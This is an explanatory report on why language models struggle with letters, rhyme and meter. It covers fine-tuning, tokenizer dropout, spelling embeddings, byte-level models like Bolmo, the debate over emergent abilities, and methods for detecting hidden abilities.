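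Running code avoids most of these problems. If a model writes a line of code to count the r's in "strawberry", the tokenizer turns the model's tokens back into text before the program runs, so the program receives all ten letters. The model only has to copy the word, without knowing how it is spelled. Xiong and colleagues set this method aside because it doesn't improve the model's knowledge of its tokens, but that hardly matters to someone who just wants the right answer. Code helps less with rhyme, because the program also needs a source of pronunciations, like the one that checked the Greek poems.

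### Practice with letters

Fine-tuning can nearly eliminate errors on a narrow task. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, trained GPT-4o on 7,790 words labelled with the number of r's in each, then tested it on 7,790 others. They did the same for "a" and "m". The table shows the percentage of words each version miscounted.

| Version | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
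|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Trained on "r" | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Trained on "a" | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Trained on "m" | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Training on "r" also removed most of the errors on "m", even though the labels contained no information about m's. The model must have already encoded a good deal of information about where the m's were, and the training taught it to use that information. Liao and Shi saw a similar effect for sounds when they fine-tuned a model to write out IPA. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains, but that can't explain the improvement on "m".

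However, training a model to count "r" or "m" did not improve its counting of "a", so practice with one letter doesn't reliably teach it to count the others. The training may not have helped with "a" because "a" occurs more than once in many words, and repeated letters are harder for models to count.

Another approach is to vary how the tokenizer splits words during training. Ordinary BPE always splits a given string in the same way, so a common sequence of letters mostly appears inside longer tokens. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) describes a tokenizer that skips some merges at random. In the toy vocabulary of "hug" and "pug", "hug" was always one token. If the tokenizer skips the last merge, the model receives "h" and "ug", and "pug" also ends in "ug". If it skips the earlier merge too, the model receives all three letters.

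The model is therefore trained on many more of the variant splits that help it learn how its tokens are spelled. Models trained this way handled rare tokens and misspellings better.

Too much randomness in how text is split hurts performance. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) tested several dropout rates when training finished models further. Moderate rates helped, but high rates produced splits too different from the ones the models had learned from, and performance fell most on the more complex tasks.

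Using dropout from the start should avoid that mismatch. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026), models usually did better with dropout in both pretraining and fine-tuning than with dropout in fine-tuning alone. The benefit was larger when data was scarce, so it may be smaller for leading models, which train on enormous amounts of text.

The method also has practical drawbacks. It produces more tokens from the same text, and *StochasTok* (2025) points out that developers lack fast software for applying it to existing tokenizers. *StochasTok* instead runs the normal tokenizer first, then splits some of its tokens at random.

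### Putting the spelling into the embedding

A model can also receive the letters along with each token. GPT-4's vocabulary has 11 tokens for "apple", and a model normally has to learn the spelling of each one separately. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, avoid this by building part of each embedding from the token's bytes:

embedding = ½ × [E + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / α]

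E is the usual learned embedding. Each r is a learned embedding for one of the token's first 16 bytes, rotated by an amount that depends on the byte's position. α keeps the two parts about the same size. Without the rotation, the byte embeddings for "art", "rat" and "tar" would have the same sum. The method adds only 256 byte embeddings and almost no computation.

Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, but only one model in each pair had the extra spelling information. Each model in the largest pair had about 900 million parameters.

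| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% | 14.8 |
| Name the letter at a position | 10.3% | 16.2% | 5.9 |
| Reverse a word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Accuracy at counting more than doubled, but the better model was still wrong almost three times out of four. If the questions were mostly about letters that do occur in the word, always answering "1" might have scored higher. The model now receives the letters, but they are added together in one list of numbers, so it has to learn to separate them. By contrast, a model that has written "b a n a n a" has each letter in its own token.

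When asked to reverse a word, both models repeated it forwards. Rabe and colleagues conclude that reversing a word takes algorithmic reasoning as well as knowledge of its letters. The models may also have been too small to infer the task from three examples. Since both scored zero, the result doesn't show whether the spelling information would help a model that could infer the task.

The method also helped with ordinary text. Models that used it needed about 8% less computation to predict text equally well, and this advantage didn't shrink as the models grew. Most of the benefit remained when Rabe and colleagues removed the rotation, so for ordinary text, which letters a token contains seems to matter more than their order.

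### How does a byte-level model group its input?

The most thorough remedy is to drop subword tokens and read bytes. The simplest byte-level models, such as ByT5, run the whole network once per byte, which is expensive. Newer designs group the bytes into patches, chunks about the size of a token, and run the largest part of the network only once per patch. Minixhofer and colleagues use this design in Bolmo, a family of byte-level models. Bolmo reads text as follows:

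1. It looks up an embedding for each byte and adds the embedding of the longest subword token that ends there.
2. A small network, the local encoder, combines each byte with the ones before it.
3. A boundary predictor decides after each byte whether a patch ends there.
4. The numbers for the last byte in each patch go to the large network, which processes the patches much as an ordinary model processes tokens.
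5. The large network's output for the latest patch is added to the numbers for each byte.
6. A second small network, the local decoder, predicts the next byte and whether it ends a patch.

Bolmo's boundary predictor can look one byte ahead. Earlier designs couldn't, so they had to predict whether a patch ended after "flower" from text that was the same whether the word was "flowers" or "flowerbed". An ordinary tokenizer avoids this problem because it has the whole text available when it splits it. With one extra byte, Bolmo's predictor matches the tokenizer more than 99% of the time.

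### Converting a finished model

Earlier byte-level models mostly started from scratch. Minixhofer and colleagues instead converted Olmo 3 7B, a finished subword model, in two stages. In the first, they left the large network unchanged and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones. The local encoder learned to produce patches that had the same effect as the original token embeddings on the network's first four layers. The local decoder learned to give each patch the same probability that Olmo 3 gave the matching token. For the token "cat", the target was:

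P(cat) = P(c) × P(a, after c) × P(t and end of patch, after ca)

The second stage trained the whole model so that the large network could learn to use the new information about bytes. This took 39.3 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of a typical budget for training a model from scratch. The first stage used another 9.8 billion tokens, but each step needed less computation because most of the network stayed fixed. *Nature* published the method in October 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

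### Was it the bytes or the data?

Bolmo scored far higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE, which tests the editing of letters and words. But Bolmo's training data included exercises in spelling, reversing and editing words, which Minixhofer and colleagues generated with CUTE's own software. Although they excluded the test words, the exercises were the same kind of task. To separate the effect of the data from that of Bolmo's design, they also trained the original Olmo 3 further on it.

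| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3, trained further | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| EXECUTE | 55.1 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| GSM8K | 73.1 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
| MATH | 37.5 | 32.0 | 29.8 |

Further training without any change of input accounted for 16.0 of the 21.7 points that Bolmo gained on CUTE, and the switch to bytes added the other 5.7. The exercises made up only about 0.04% of the training data, so a small amount of practice had a large effect. Some of the 16 points may reflect familiarity with the tasks more than better spelling, but the exercises were all in English and scores also rose in other languages.

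A model can receive every letter and still be poor at editing letters. Minixhofer and colleagues found that their byte-level models didn't learn these skills in such a short training run unless the data included the exercises. Three byte-level models that other groups had trained from scratch scored between 50.8 and 54.2 on CUTE, slightly below the original Olmo 3, which had probably seen much more text.

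The lower mathematics scores came mainly from the further training, since Olmo 3 lost about as much when trained further without switching to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that both models forgot some of what they knew because the new data was less varied.

There is also evidence that seeing letters can help models by much more than 5.7 points. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) cites an earlier finding that ordinary subword models score close to 100% on EXECUTE in Amharic, despite having seen very little of it. Tokenizers typically have no merges for Amharic script, so the models receive it as single bytes. The comparison with English is imperfect because an Amharic character usually stands for a consonant and its vowel, which makes words shorter. But lack of practice can't explain why models edit English words less accurately than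 Amharic ones.

### Where should the letters be visible?

Bolmo's small gain may be partly due to its design. Its large network still works with patches that closely match the old tokens, so only the small networks at either end work with single bytes. Edman and Fraser tested whether this matters by training models from scratch with different mixtures of layers that process every byte and layers that process only one position per word.

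They then trained each model further, either on letter tasks alone or on ordinary text with 1% letter tasks mixed in. The table gives CUTE scores for 24-layer models and their speed relative to the pure byte-level model.

| Design | Letter tasks only | 1% letter tasks | Training speed | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer reads bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 18 word-level layers, interleaved with byte-level ones | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
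| 18 word-level layers, arranged much like Bolmo's | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Subword tokens | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 | 3.62 |

With intensive practice, all the byte-level designs did about twice as well as the subword model. In the more realistic mixture, the design most like Bolmo's did worse than the subword model, while the one that interleaved the two kinds of layer did better at the same speed.

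In a smaller experiment, Edman and Fraser found that attention was the important part. A 12-layer model with ten word-level layers scored 0.0 after training on letter tasks alone. The score rose to 64.0 when they let the attention in those ten layers work on single bytes, but reached just 1.4 when they changed only the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. This makes sense because tasks like swapping two letters require the model to relate one letter to another.

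These models had at most about 400 million parameters and trained on up to 4 billion words, so the ranking could change at larger scales. Bolmo uses recurrent layers instead of attention in its local networks, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

### Why did leading developers keep subword tokens?

Byte-level models looked competitive in research papers for years but did not displace subword models. Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, wrote in December 2025 that byte-level models had remained "a research curiosity". Minixhofer and colleagues think this is because researchers compared new byte-level models with subword models that they had also trained from scratch. Meanwhile, leading developers kept improving their data, designs and later training, and few groups had the resources to repeat that work for bytes.

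Converting an existing model avoids much of the training a new one would need, and can even reuse the original model's later training. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, calculated how its weights differed from the base model's, and added the difference to Bolmo's weights. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the Olmo 3 version's 66.9%.

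Bolmo is still slower than Olmo 3. It writes about 125 bytes a second, compared with 150 for Olmo 3, and takes about 1 second to read 72,000 bytes, compared with 0.8. It could overtake Olmo 3 with patches of about 6.6 bytes or more, but its quality would drop somewhat. These figures are for one request at a time, while companies process many requests together. Doing that efficiently is harder when each patch can contain a different number of bytes, and Minixhofer and colleagues leave it to future work.

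Switching to byte-level models would also bring little benefit to most users, because ordinary software already counts letters perfectly. A stronger reason to switch may be computer code and biological sequences, where single characters matter, as one of Bolmo's developers told LMU Munich. In its October announcement, the university described byte-level models as not yet a practical alternative.

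### Do bytes help with rhyme and meter?

Neither Minixhofer and colleagues nor Edman and Fraser tested poetry. Belouadi and Eger (2022) ran the most direct test of whether bytes help a model write verse. In *ByGPT5*, they built small byte-level models from the decoder of ByT5 and fine-tuned them on four-line passages of English and German verse. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and mT5, which use subword tokens, on these passages. Each model received a rhyme scheme, a meter and a level of alliteration, and classifiers checked whether its poems matched.

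The ByGPT5 models scored 5% to 20% higher than GPT-2 on rhyme in both languages, and ByT5 scored about 5% higher than mT5. Human judges ranked ByGPT5's English rhymes just behind those of human poets and well ahead of GPT-2's, many of which were imperfect. All the models scored about the same on meter.

Belouadi and Eger attribute the difference to meter's dependence on syllables, which subword models can learn reasonably well. Another reason could be that English spelling hardly marks stress, so letters add little. The result was similar for Galician scansion, where ByT5 did only slightly better than mT5.

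The advantage of letter-level input in rhyme also depended on having enough poems to learn from. When Belouadi and Eger used only 5% of the English verse, about 33,000 passages, every model rhymed much worse and the gap between them shrank.

The comparison isn't fully controlled, since GPT-2 and ByGPT5 also differed in their earlier training. The byte-level models were also slow for their size, with the smallest ByGPT5 only marginally faster than a GPT-2 nearly five times as large.

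Nobody seems to have repeated this test with a modern byte-level model. Bolmo would be a good candidate, because researchers could compare it with the version of Olmo 3 trained on the same data and measure how much access to letters improves rhyming when almost everything else is equal.

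## Do these abilities appear suddenly?

Language models mostly improve gradually as developers give them more parameters, text and computation, but on some tasks the improvement looks abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Performance stays close to guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict this rise.

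"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes several examples that involve digits, letters or sounds. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reached 68 billion. Scores on transliterating from IPA and unscrambling the letters of a word rose sharply at about the same sizes. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit addition and subtraction, and 175 billion for four and five digits. Safety researchers care whether abilities like these really arrive without warning because, if they do, dangerous ones might too.

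### What does a strict score do to the curve?

The best-known reply is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. They looked at the abilities researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

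An exact-match score can make steady progress in spelling look like a jump. If a model gets each letter right with probability p, independently of the others, it spells an n-letter word correctly with probability pⁿ. The same formula applies to the 140 syllables of a sonnet in regular pentameter, if p is the chance that each syllable fits the meter.

| Each letter or syllable right | Ten-letter word fully right | Sonnet fully right |
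|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.08% |
| 99% | 90% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

Someone who grades whole sonnets would see almost no improvement as the share of syllables the model gets right rose from 80% to 95%, and then a large improvement as it rose from 99% to 99.9%.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that gets half its letters right spells one ten-letter word in 1,024 correctly, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such words. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 family many more sums than earlier tests had and found that even the small models did better than chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size.

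Wei and colleagues had already noticed that as small models grow, they assign more probability to the right answer while their accuracy stays flat. They thought strict scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because abilities also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. But multiple choice is scored strictly too. If there are two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it gave each option, and the jumps disappeared.

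Partial credit can also mislead. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so counting wrong digits scores them equally, though 22 is much closer to 21. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, use this example to argue that a smooth measure is easy to find for any task but may have little to do with learning the task.

### Where does independence fail?

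The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they aren't. For example, a model that has memorized the spelling of 80% of words and gets every letter of the others wrong would get 80% of letters right. It would also get 80% of words right, but the formula predicts only 11%.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and word scores can't show where. PaLM's share of words spelled correctly rose from 32% to 89%. If the words had seven letters and errors on each letter were independent, its accuracy per letter rose only from 85% to 98%. If the errors clustered by word, the larger model knew many more spellings. A researcher would need the scores for single letters to tell which happened.

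Errors in meter also cluster, because some lines are harder than others and one missing syllable can shift the stresses in the rest of a line. In long addition, the formula fits missed carries better than misaligned numbers, which make many digits wrong at once.

### Do repeated training runs agree?

Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, because training large models many times would cost too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds, the random numbers that set a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. One task was addition, with the digits in reverse order and hints showing which digits belong together. The training examples used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used numbers of 40 digits.

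At many model sizes, some training runs produced models that could add the longer numbers, while the rest produced models that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on luck.

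Strict scoring doesn't explain the two groups. They remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, based on the probability the model assigned to the least likely token of the right answer. The experiments also showed a minimum model size, since no run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the researchers varied the width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a single run improves is a poor guide to the smallest model that could learn the task.

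They found a similar split in a real language model. They erased part of the top of Qwen2.5 0.5B and retrained it 80 times on news mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every run scored about 0%. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% every run scored around the 25% expected from guessing or better. The failed runs scored 0% because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the ability that appeared suddenly was using the answer format.

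*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this result to changes during training. In ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, some abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times. Each appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the relevant task.

### Percolation: how small links can produce a threshold

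Lubana and colleagues propose an explanation for why some learning has a threshold. They trained a model on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words go together. For example, a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone can't walk. The language had 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes.

The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, it rather suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects can go together, and soon afterwards it got much better at unscrambling sentences. Later it began to accept valid pairs of entities and descriptive properties that it had never seen together. The model's loss, a continuous measure of its prediction errors, also dropped at these transitions, so strict scoring didn't produce them.

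The last transition resembles percolation, a process that physicists and mathematicians study in networks. In this network, each entity and each property is a dot, and a line joins an entity to a property whenever the training text contains that pair. If the text describes a man as walking and as stoic, and a lawyer as walking, a chain of lines connects "lawyer" to "stoic", and a model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters and such inferences rarely work. As lines accumulate, the clusters merge, and past a critical number of lines, one cluster contains a large share of the dots.

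In a network with E entities and K properties, the critical number of lines is about √(E × K). One class in the artificial language has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its critical number is about 400 lines out of 162,000 possible entity-property pairs. A model could therefore start to generalize across the class after seeing about 0.25% of the pairs.

The theory also predicts that the training needed to reach the transition is proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as much training. Lubana and colleagues found this for descriptive properties. But for unscrambling sentences that depend on those properties, four times as many would take about eight times as much training, and they have no explanation for that.

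### Learning what letters a token contains

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) applied percolation to spelling in *The Strawberry Problem*. They argue that in ordinary text, writers rarely mention the letters in words because readers can see them, so a model has to piece spellings together from scattered evidence.

They trained small models on 19 ways of editing a 16-word sentence. Seven tasks involve whole words, such as deleting one word or reversing the order of all of them. Twelve involve letters, such as deleting every "r" or writing each word backwards. None involves counting, despite the paper's title. Each word is a single token standing for a random string of four, six or eight letters, so a model can't use grammar or meaning to guess its spelling. It can learn spellings only from edits that break up a word, because the result then appears as single letters.

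The letter skills appeared late and suddenly, and even later with larger vocabularies or longer tokens. Vocabulary size and token length affected the word skills much less. The table shows how many training steps models with four-letter tokens took to pass 0.5% accuracy on the letter tasks. For the models in the last two rows, Cosma and colleagues added a small network that gives the model information about each token's letters.

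| Vocabulary | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 words | Over 750,000 | 180,000 | 81,000 |
| 16,384 words | Over 750,000 | 260,000 | 110,000 |
| 8,192 words, letters added | 77,000 | 53,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 words, letters added | 110,000 | 53,000 | 45,000 |

Without the added letters, a model needed about 15 times as many parameters to learn the smaller vocabulary equally fast.

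Cosma and colleagues treat tokens as the entities and letters as their properties. For a vocabulary of V tokens with k letters each, they predict that the skills will appear after a number of steps proportional to √(V × k). Doubling the vocabulary should multiply the steps by √2, or 1.41. In the table, the ratio is 1.44 for the models with 45 million parameters and 1.36 for those with 150 million. These ratios fit the square-root rule much better than the assumption that a model needs a fixed number of examples of every token, which would give a ratio of 2.

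The fit doesn't prove that percolation is the cause, since something else could produce the same square-root rule. In the language that Lubana and colleagues built, "lawyer" and "man" belong to the same class, so what the model learns about one helps with the other. Random strings have no such classes. Two of them may share an "r", but the model can't use that to predict their other letters.

Exact-match scoring probably also causes part of the suddenness. To write a whole sentence of four-letter words backwards, the model has to get 64 letters right. If its errors are independent, it must get about 92% of letters right to pass the 0.5% mark, or about 96% with eight-letter words. A model could therefore learn most of the spellings before the skill counts as having emerged, and longer tokens would delay emergence even if they were no harder to learn. Cosma and colleagues defend exact-match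 scoring by citing evidence from Lubana and colleagues that softer measures change at the same points, but that evidence comes from different tasks. Scoring doesn't explain the effect of vocabulary size, because a larger vocabulary doesn't make the answers longer.

They also trained models on Wikipedia sentences, using the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers. Without the added letters, the models never learned the letter tasks. These models were tiny, though, and far larger ones do learn to spell most of their tokens.

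### Three routes to a jump

A sudden improvement can come from strict scoring, from a threshold in learning, or from a change of format, tokenizer, reasoning or tools that exposes a skill the model already had. Each of these causes should produce different evidence.

| Cause of the jump | All-or-nothing score | Partial credit | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress under a strict score | Steep rise, later for longer answers | Steady rise | Similar results |
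| Threshold in learning | Steep rise | Still a steep rise | Some succeed and some fail near the threshold |
| Exposed skill | Step when the conditions change | Usually a step too | The same model improves without retraining |

It is hard to tell whether a new tokenizer revealed an ability that was already there, because developers normally train a new model to go with it. The new model may have learned something that the old one never did.

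These causes can also combine. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to write out its steps helped with eight-digit addition only in models with at least about 40 million parameters. Writing out the steps helps only if the model is good enough at each one, so a method that reveals a skill can have its own threshold.

Arithmetic shows all three. Larger models could do longer sums, and GPT-3's progress looked smooth when scored by the number of wrong digits. Both results fit the explanation that strict scoring hides gradual progress. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, some runs succeeded and others failed, which fits a threshold in learning, at least for sums longer than those in training. Adding commas to numbers and having models write out their reasoning improved trained models immediately, so part of the skill was already there. Wei and colleagues note that PaLM with 62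 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest better training data and the way PaLM's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits as possible reasons, but nobody has separated the two.

Letter counting is harder to classify. The answer is usually a single token, so errors can't compound over a long output, though the model may still have to get several internal steps right. Scores on a related task, counting all the letters in a string, rose fairly smoothly across three sizes of Qwen3.5. The biggest sudden gains came when models wrote out their count with the letters separated, which is consistent with exposing a skill they already had. The late onset that Cosma and colleagues found was in spelling, which is only one part of counting, and only in small models.

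The "strawberry" question is a particularly bad guide to whether these abilities appear suddenly. An answer can only be right or wrong, so a slight shift in probability from "2" to "3" looks like an overnight fix. Developers may also have trained their models on the question. Rabe and colleagues found that leading models answered it correctly in November 2025 but could still fail on slight variations. For example, Gemini got it wrong when they misspelled the word with an extra "r" and added a confusing remark in parentheses. They also present chats from January 2026 as evidence that recent models had learned the answer in training. A model that has memorized the answer will suddenly start getting this question right without getting any better at other words.

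For rhyme, Branwen reported that GPT-3 improved slowly with size, without the breakthroughs seen in other abilities. Errors have little room to compound within a single pair of words, but they do compound across a whole poem, which is what readers judge. A Shakespearean sonnet has seven rhyming pairs, so a model that rhymes 70% of pairs would rhyme every pair in only 8% of sonnets, while one that rhymes 95% would do so in 70%. Some of the surprise in November 2022 could therefore have come from a modest improvement per pair. But the rhymes also appeared at the same time as OpenAI's new preference training, which fits better with the training exposing a skill the model already had than with the model reaching a threshold in size.

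Percolation suggests why rhyme might improve slowly even if learning it involves thresholds. Suppose a model learns random pairs from verse, all drawn from 100 words that rhyme with each other. After 25 pairs, about 60 of the words still have no partner. After 100 pairs, about 80 of the words belong to one connected group, and the model could in principle infer that any two of them rhyme. Each rhyme family would make this jump at a different time, early for "day" and late for families that poets rarely use, so the average over the whole vocabulary would improve gradually. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require tracking separate rhyme families during training.

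### Does a jump matter, and can anyone predict it?

Some researchers think the shape of the curve has received too much attention. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on the study of complex systems to argue that emergence requires a change in how a system is organized, after which a simpler description is enough to predict its behavior. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt a similar standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have never been tested this way. By this standard, rhyme could count as emergent despite its slow gains if a model replaces thousands of memorized pairs with a few features for vowels and final consonants. A sudden improvement on "strawberry" would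 not count if the model had only memorized the answer.

Better scoring methods only partly solve the problem of forecasting when an ability will appear. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), predicting how well larger models will do on particular tasks remains difficult even with carefully chosen measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, warns that tests of smaller or partly trained models offer limited assurance about the finished model. It adds that a model's internals and its behavior may change at different times.

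If the internal change comes first, that gap could give advance warning of the ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with the same configuration and watched for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head typically formed 975 steps before induction appeared, a lead of about 15% of training.

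The warning sign can also be wrong. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful in itself, the head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Requiring a second sign from the same mechanism removed these false alarms. The method needs a known mechanism to watch, and so far it has worked only in small models. For rhyme, one candidate is the attention head that carries sound information in Llama 3.2 1B, but nobody seems to have tracked when that head forms or whether better rhymes follow.

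## How can a tester tell a hidden ability from a missing one?

In 2020, when people showed GPT-3 failing at a task, Gwern Branwen could often get it to succeed by changing the prompt. Branwen concluded that sampling, or having a model write answers, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Testers should therefore check whether any prompt works instead of relying on one.

The best argument for this rule is that luck rarely produces success at a hard task, but many things can cause failure. A child can easily fail an IQ test because they dislike the examiner, but hardly anyone gets a high score by accident. GPT-3 did worse than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but a better prompt raised its score above 70%. It also translated French worse when the prompt included ten solved examples than when it contained only a template. Gary Marcus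 and Ernest Davis collected questions that GPT-3 seemed unable to answer, but they had asked them through a text-adventure game built on the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay asked GPT-3 the failed questions directly, it answered half of them correctly.

With the rule by itself, though, nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability such as rhyming, because there is always another prompt to try. The rule would also credit a model with rhyming when the prompt included a whole rhyming dictionary, even though success would then show only that the model can look words up.

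Before considering that a language model might be unable to do a task, Branwen ruled out four other causes: a context window that is too short, a poor prompt, tokens that hide what the model needs, and bad luck in sampling. A tester can stop looking once all four are ruled out, but tokenization is hard to rule out for rhyme because no ordinary respelling shows how words sound.

A tester can also use repeated failures to support a weaker claim, that few sensible prompts work. If a share f of sensible prompts would work, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all fail is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 10% and n = 30, that chance is about 4%, so 30 failures are good evidence that fewer than one sensible prompt in ten works. They don't show that none does, and they are weaker evidence if one person wrote all the prompts, because those prompts tend to share faults.

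The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can reveal more than the answer it gives. When Branwen tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s), it gave "0" and "1" almost exactly equal probability, however many examples the prompt contained. A model with even a partial grasp of the task would probably have leaned toward the right answer, so the even split is evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability, at least when answering immediately.

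*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This definition works better for a model that refuses to answer than for one that miscounts letters, because the second model is already trying in any sense that applies to it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) offers a more practical standard, under which a claim about ability is only a claim about a test setup unless it states how the testers tried to draw the ability out. For example, it is true, and anyone can check, that GPT-3.5 usually fails to add seven-digit numbers when they have no commas and a final carry lengthens the answer, but the broader claim that it can't add seven-digit numbers is false.

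### Six tests

A tester can change one thing at a time, starting with the form of the input. If the model succeeds once the letters have spaces between them, hidden letters were probably part of the problem. If it still fails, the tester learns less, because delimiters such as spaces make the input longer and unlike most text the model has read. Delimiters can also help for unrelated reasons, as when commas helped models count whole words. A good control adds the same number of delimiters in places where they shouldn't help, as Singh and Strouse did when they grouped digits from the wrong end.

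A tester can next ask the model to perform the same operation on units that tokenization doesn't hide, which is how CUTE separates editing from spelling. To recognize a rhyme, a model has to compare two sequences of sounds from the stressed vowel onward. A tester can ask for the same comparison with words, such as whether "red BLUE green" and "black BLUE green" match from the capitalized word onward. If the model fails, it either can't make the comparison or misunderstands the question, and knowing more about sounds wouldn't fix that. If it succeeds, it can make the comparison, though colors may be easier to compare than phonemes.

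The tester can also supply the missing fact, such as a pronunciation for rhyme or a syllable split for meter. If the model now succeeds, it either didn't know the fact or didn't recall it when it was needed. Asking for the fact separately shows which. If the model still fails, it may be unable to read the notation. Success with a hint may overstate the model's ability, since a model can match the ends of two transcriptions without knowing anything about sound. The tester can check whether the model uses the hint by giving a false one. If the tester gives "night" the pronunciation of "knit", a model that uses the hint should stop saying that "night" rhymes with "kite".

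Probing a model's inner layers can reveal information that never reaches the answer, like the letter counts that Datta and colleagues found inside models that miscounted. The model may not use that information, so a stronger test is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Failing to find the information doesn't prove it is missing, since a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form.

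Light fine-tuning can show a model what the task is and how to answer, but it can also teach the skill itself. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that accuracy can rise in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the examples:

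EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Both are in bits, and a pure guess on a yes-or-no question has a loss of 1 bit. Suppose a model guesses at first, then suddenly improves to its final loss of 0.1 bits. It has absorbed about 9 bits if the improvement comes after 10 examples, and about 270 bits if it comes after 300.

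A large gain from few bits suggests that most of the ability was already there. A low bit total isn't enough without the gain, because random labels also give a total near zero. The measure can still mislead when the model lacks only a short rule, because a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, as Donoway and colleagues show with toy models. A model could quickly learn that "-ight" sounds like "-ite", so the tester should use rhyme families that weren't in the training examples.

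A tester can also distinguish revealing an ability from teaching one by limiting how many parameters the training can change. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 27B, which has a hidden tendency to express emotional distress. Training 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the model brought out this tendency about as strongly as training all of them. Getting the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, took at least 25%. But Gemma can presumably write Greek already, so the method may measure how far a behavior is from the model's habits rather than whether the model has the skill.

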